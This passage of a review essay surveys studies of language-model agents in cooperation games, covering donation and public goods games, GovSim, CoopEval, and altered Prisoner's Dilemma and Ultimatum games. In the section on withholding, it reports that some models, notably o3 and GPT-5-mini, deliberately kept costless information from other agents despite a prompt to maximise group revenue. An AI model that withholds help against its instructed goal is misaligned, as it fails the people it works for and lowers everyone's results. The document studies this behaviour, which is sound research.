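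Praise and criticism might encourage giving whether or not it increases an agent's own reward, so these figures alone do not show that the agents were calculating. The versions with a known last round are more informative because agents could still gossip, yet reasoning models mostly refused to give, while some chat models gave often. Reasoning models also gave more when the discount factor was higher. Neither a habit of keeping nor a habit of responding to praise explains all of this, so a calculated best response is the better explanation for the reasoning models, at least when the prompt tells them to pursue their own reward.

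Agents in the same study gave less and less to a newcomer that always refused, as bad reports about it accumulated. Language models may be less reliable at judging reputations in larger groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that cooperation in groups is stable under norms by which an agent helps only when every member has a good reputation. Current language models tend to judge too leniently, which could let free-riders exploit the others in the long run.

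*CoopEval* also varied whether cooperating was in an agent's own interest. All six of its models always defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The chat models' generosity in the earlier public goods game may therefore have been specific to older models, or to prompts that didn't specify a goal.

The researchers then let agents play repeatedly, see one another's records, sign contracts or delegate their choices to a mediator whose plan was public. Contracts and mediators increased cooperation the most, while repetition helped much less when agents faced a mix of other models. Most agents justified their decisions at least partly by their own payoffs. The agents did not learn, but the researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased in this population when these arrangements were in place,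 which suggests that the cooperative models were not simply letting others exploit them.

In GovSim, a 2024 test described in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), groups of language-model agents share a resource that grows back and must limit how much they take to preserve it. Most groups failed. The agents may have misjudged how much the resource could bear, so this result alone does not show that they calculated that taking more would benefit them.

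### Withholding what costs nothing to give

If agents withhold things only because giving lowers their own payoff, they should have no reason to withhold what they can give without loss. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required pieces of information held by others. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy and lost nothing. The prompt told all agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, and every agent could see who held which piece.

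OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. To find out why, the researchers automated each half of the exchange in turn:

| Model | Agents make all decisions | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
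| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did well when a program shared the information for them, which shows that they were able to do the tasks. They did badly when a program made the requests and they only had to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information, and report that the agents' written reasoning often described this as deliberate.

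The evidence is strongest for GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45 per cent of requests even when the agents made all the decisions. Under the same conditions, o3-mini answered 95 per cent, so its poor result with automated requests may have another cause, such as the number of requests. The program asked every holder of every missing piece in every round.

Withholding lowers the group's revenue, so it is not a best response to the goal in the prompt. An agent that cares only about its own revenue does equally well by withholding or sharing, as with a budgeted gift that takes no time, so self-interest does not explain why it would choose to withhold. The agents may have treated the task as a competition, since they could see how many tasks the others had completed. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of models that had withheld information. This would be expected if the agents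 were close to indifferent, but the bonus could also have changed how they understood the task.

### Familiar games and the wording of the rules

Models' training text includes discussions of these games. A model that defects in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma may have derived that choice from the payoffs or may be repeating a well-known answer. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

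Bin Tareaf tested whether models were recalling answers to familiar games by changing the payoffs so that the usual answer became wrong. In one version of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating was the best choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. It seems to have carried over last-round defection from the usual game, even though defecting in this version only lost it points.

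He also changed the Ultimatum Game, in which one agent proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in his version it gave the responder 40 points. Only R1-Distill, the one reasoning model among the twelve tested, consistently accepted offers of 40 or more and rejected most lower ones. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

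Most of these small models seem to follow habits tied to particular games. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma but contributed everything in the public goods game, even though defecting earns an agent more in a single round of either game.

Small changes in presentation could also reverse a model's behaviour, though they rarely did. When Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changing the content of the prompt, for example by telling an agent to be selfish, did so in 56 of 111. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described their public goods game as a community project, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent in a single run, while Llama behaved as before.

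Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models might have given more at higher discount factors because they recalled textbook answers, which cover both the threshold for reciprocity and the argument against giving in a game with a known end. Wording is unlikely to explain the result. R1-Distill's choices in the altered Ultimatum Game suggest that a reasoning model can follow unfamiliar payoffs, though this is only one small model. A similar change to the donation game would test for recall more directly. If donors received a bonus larger than the cost of giving, an agent calculating its payoffs would give even in the last round, while one repeating the textbook answer would still refuse.
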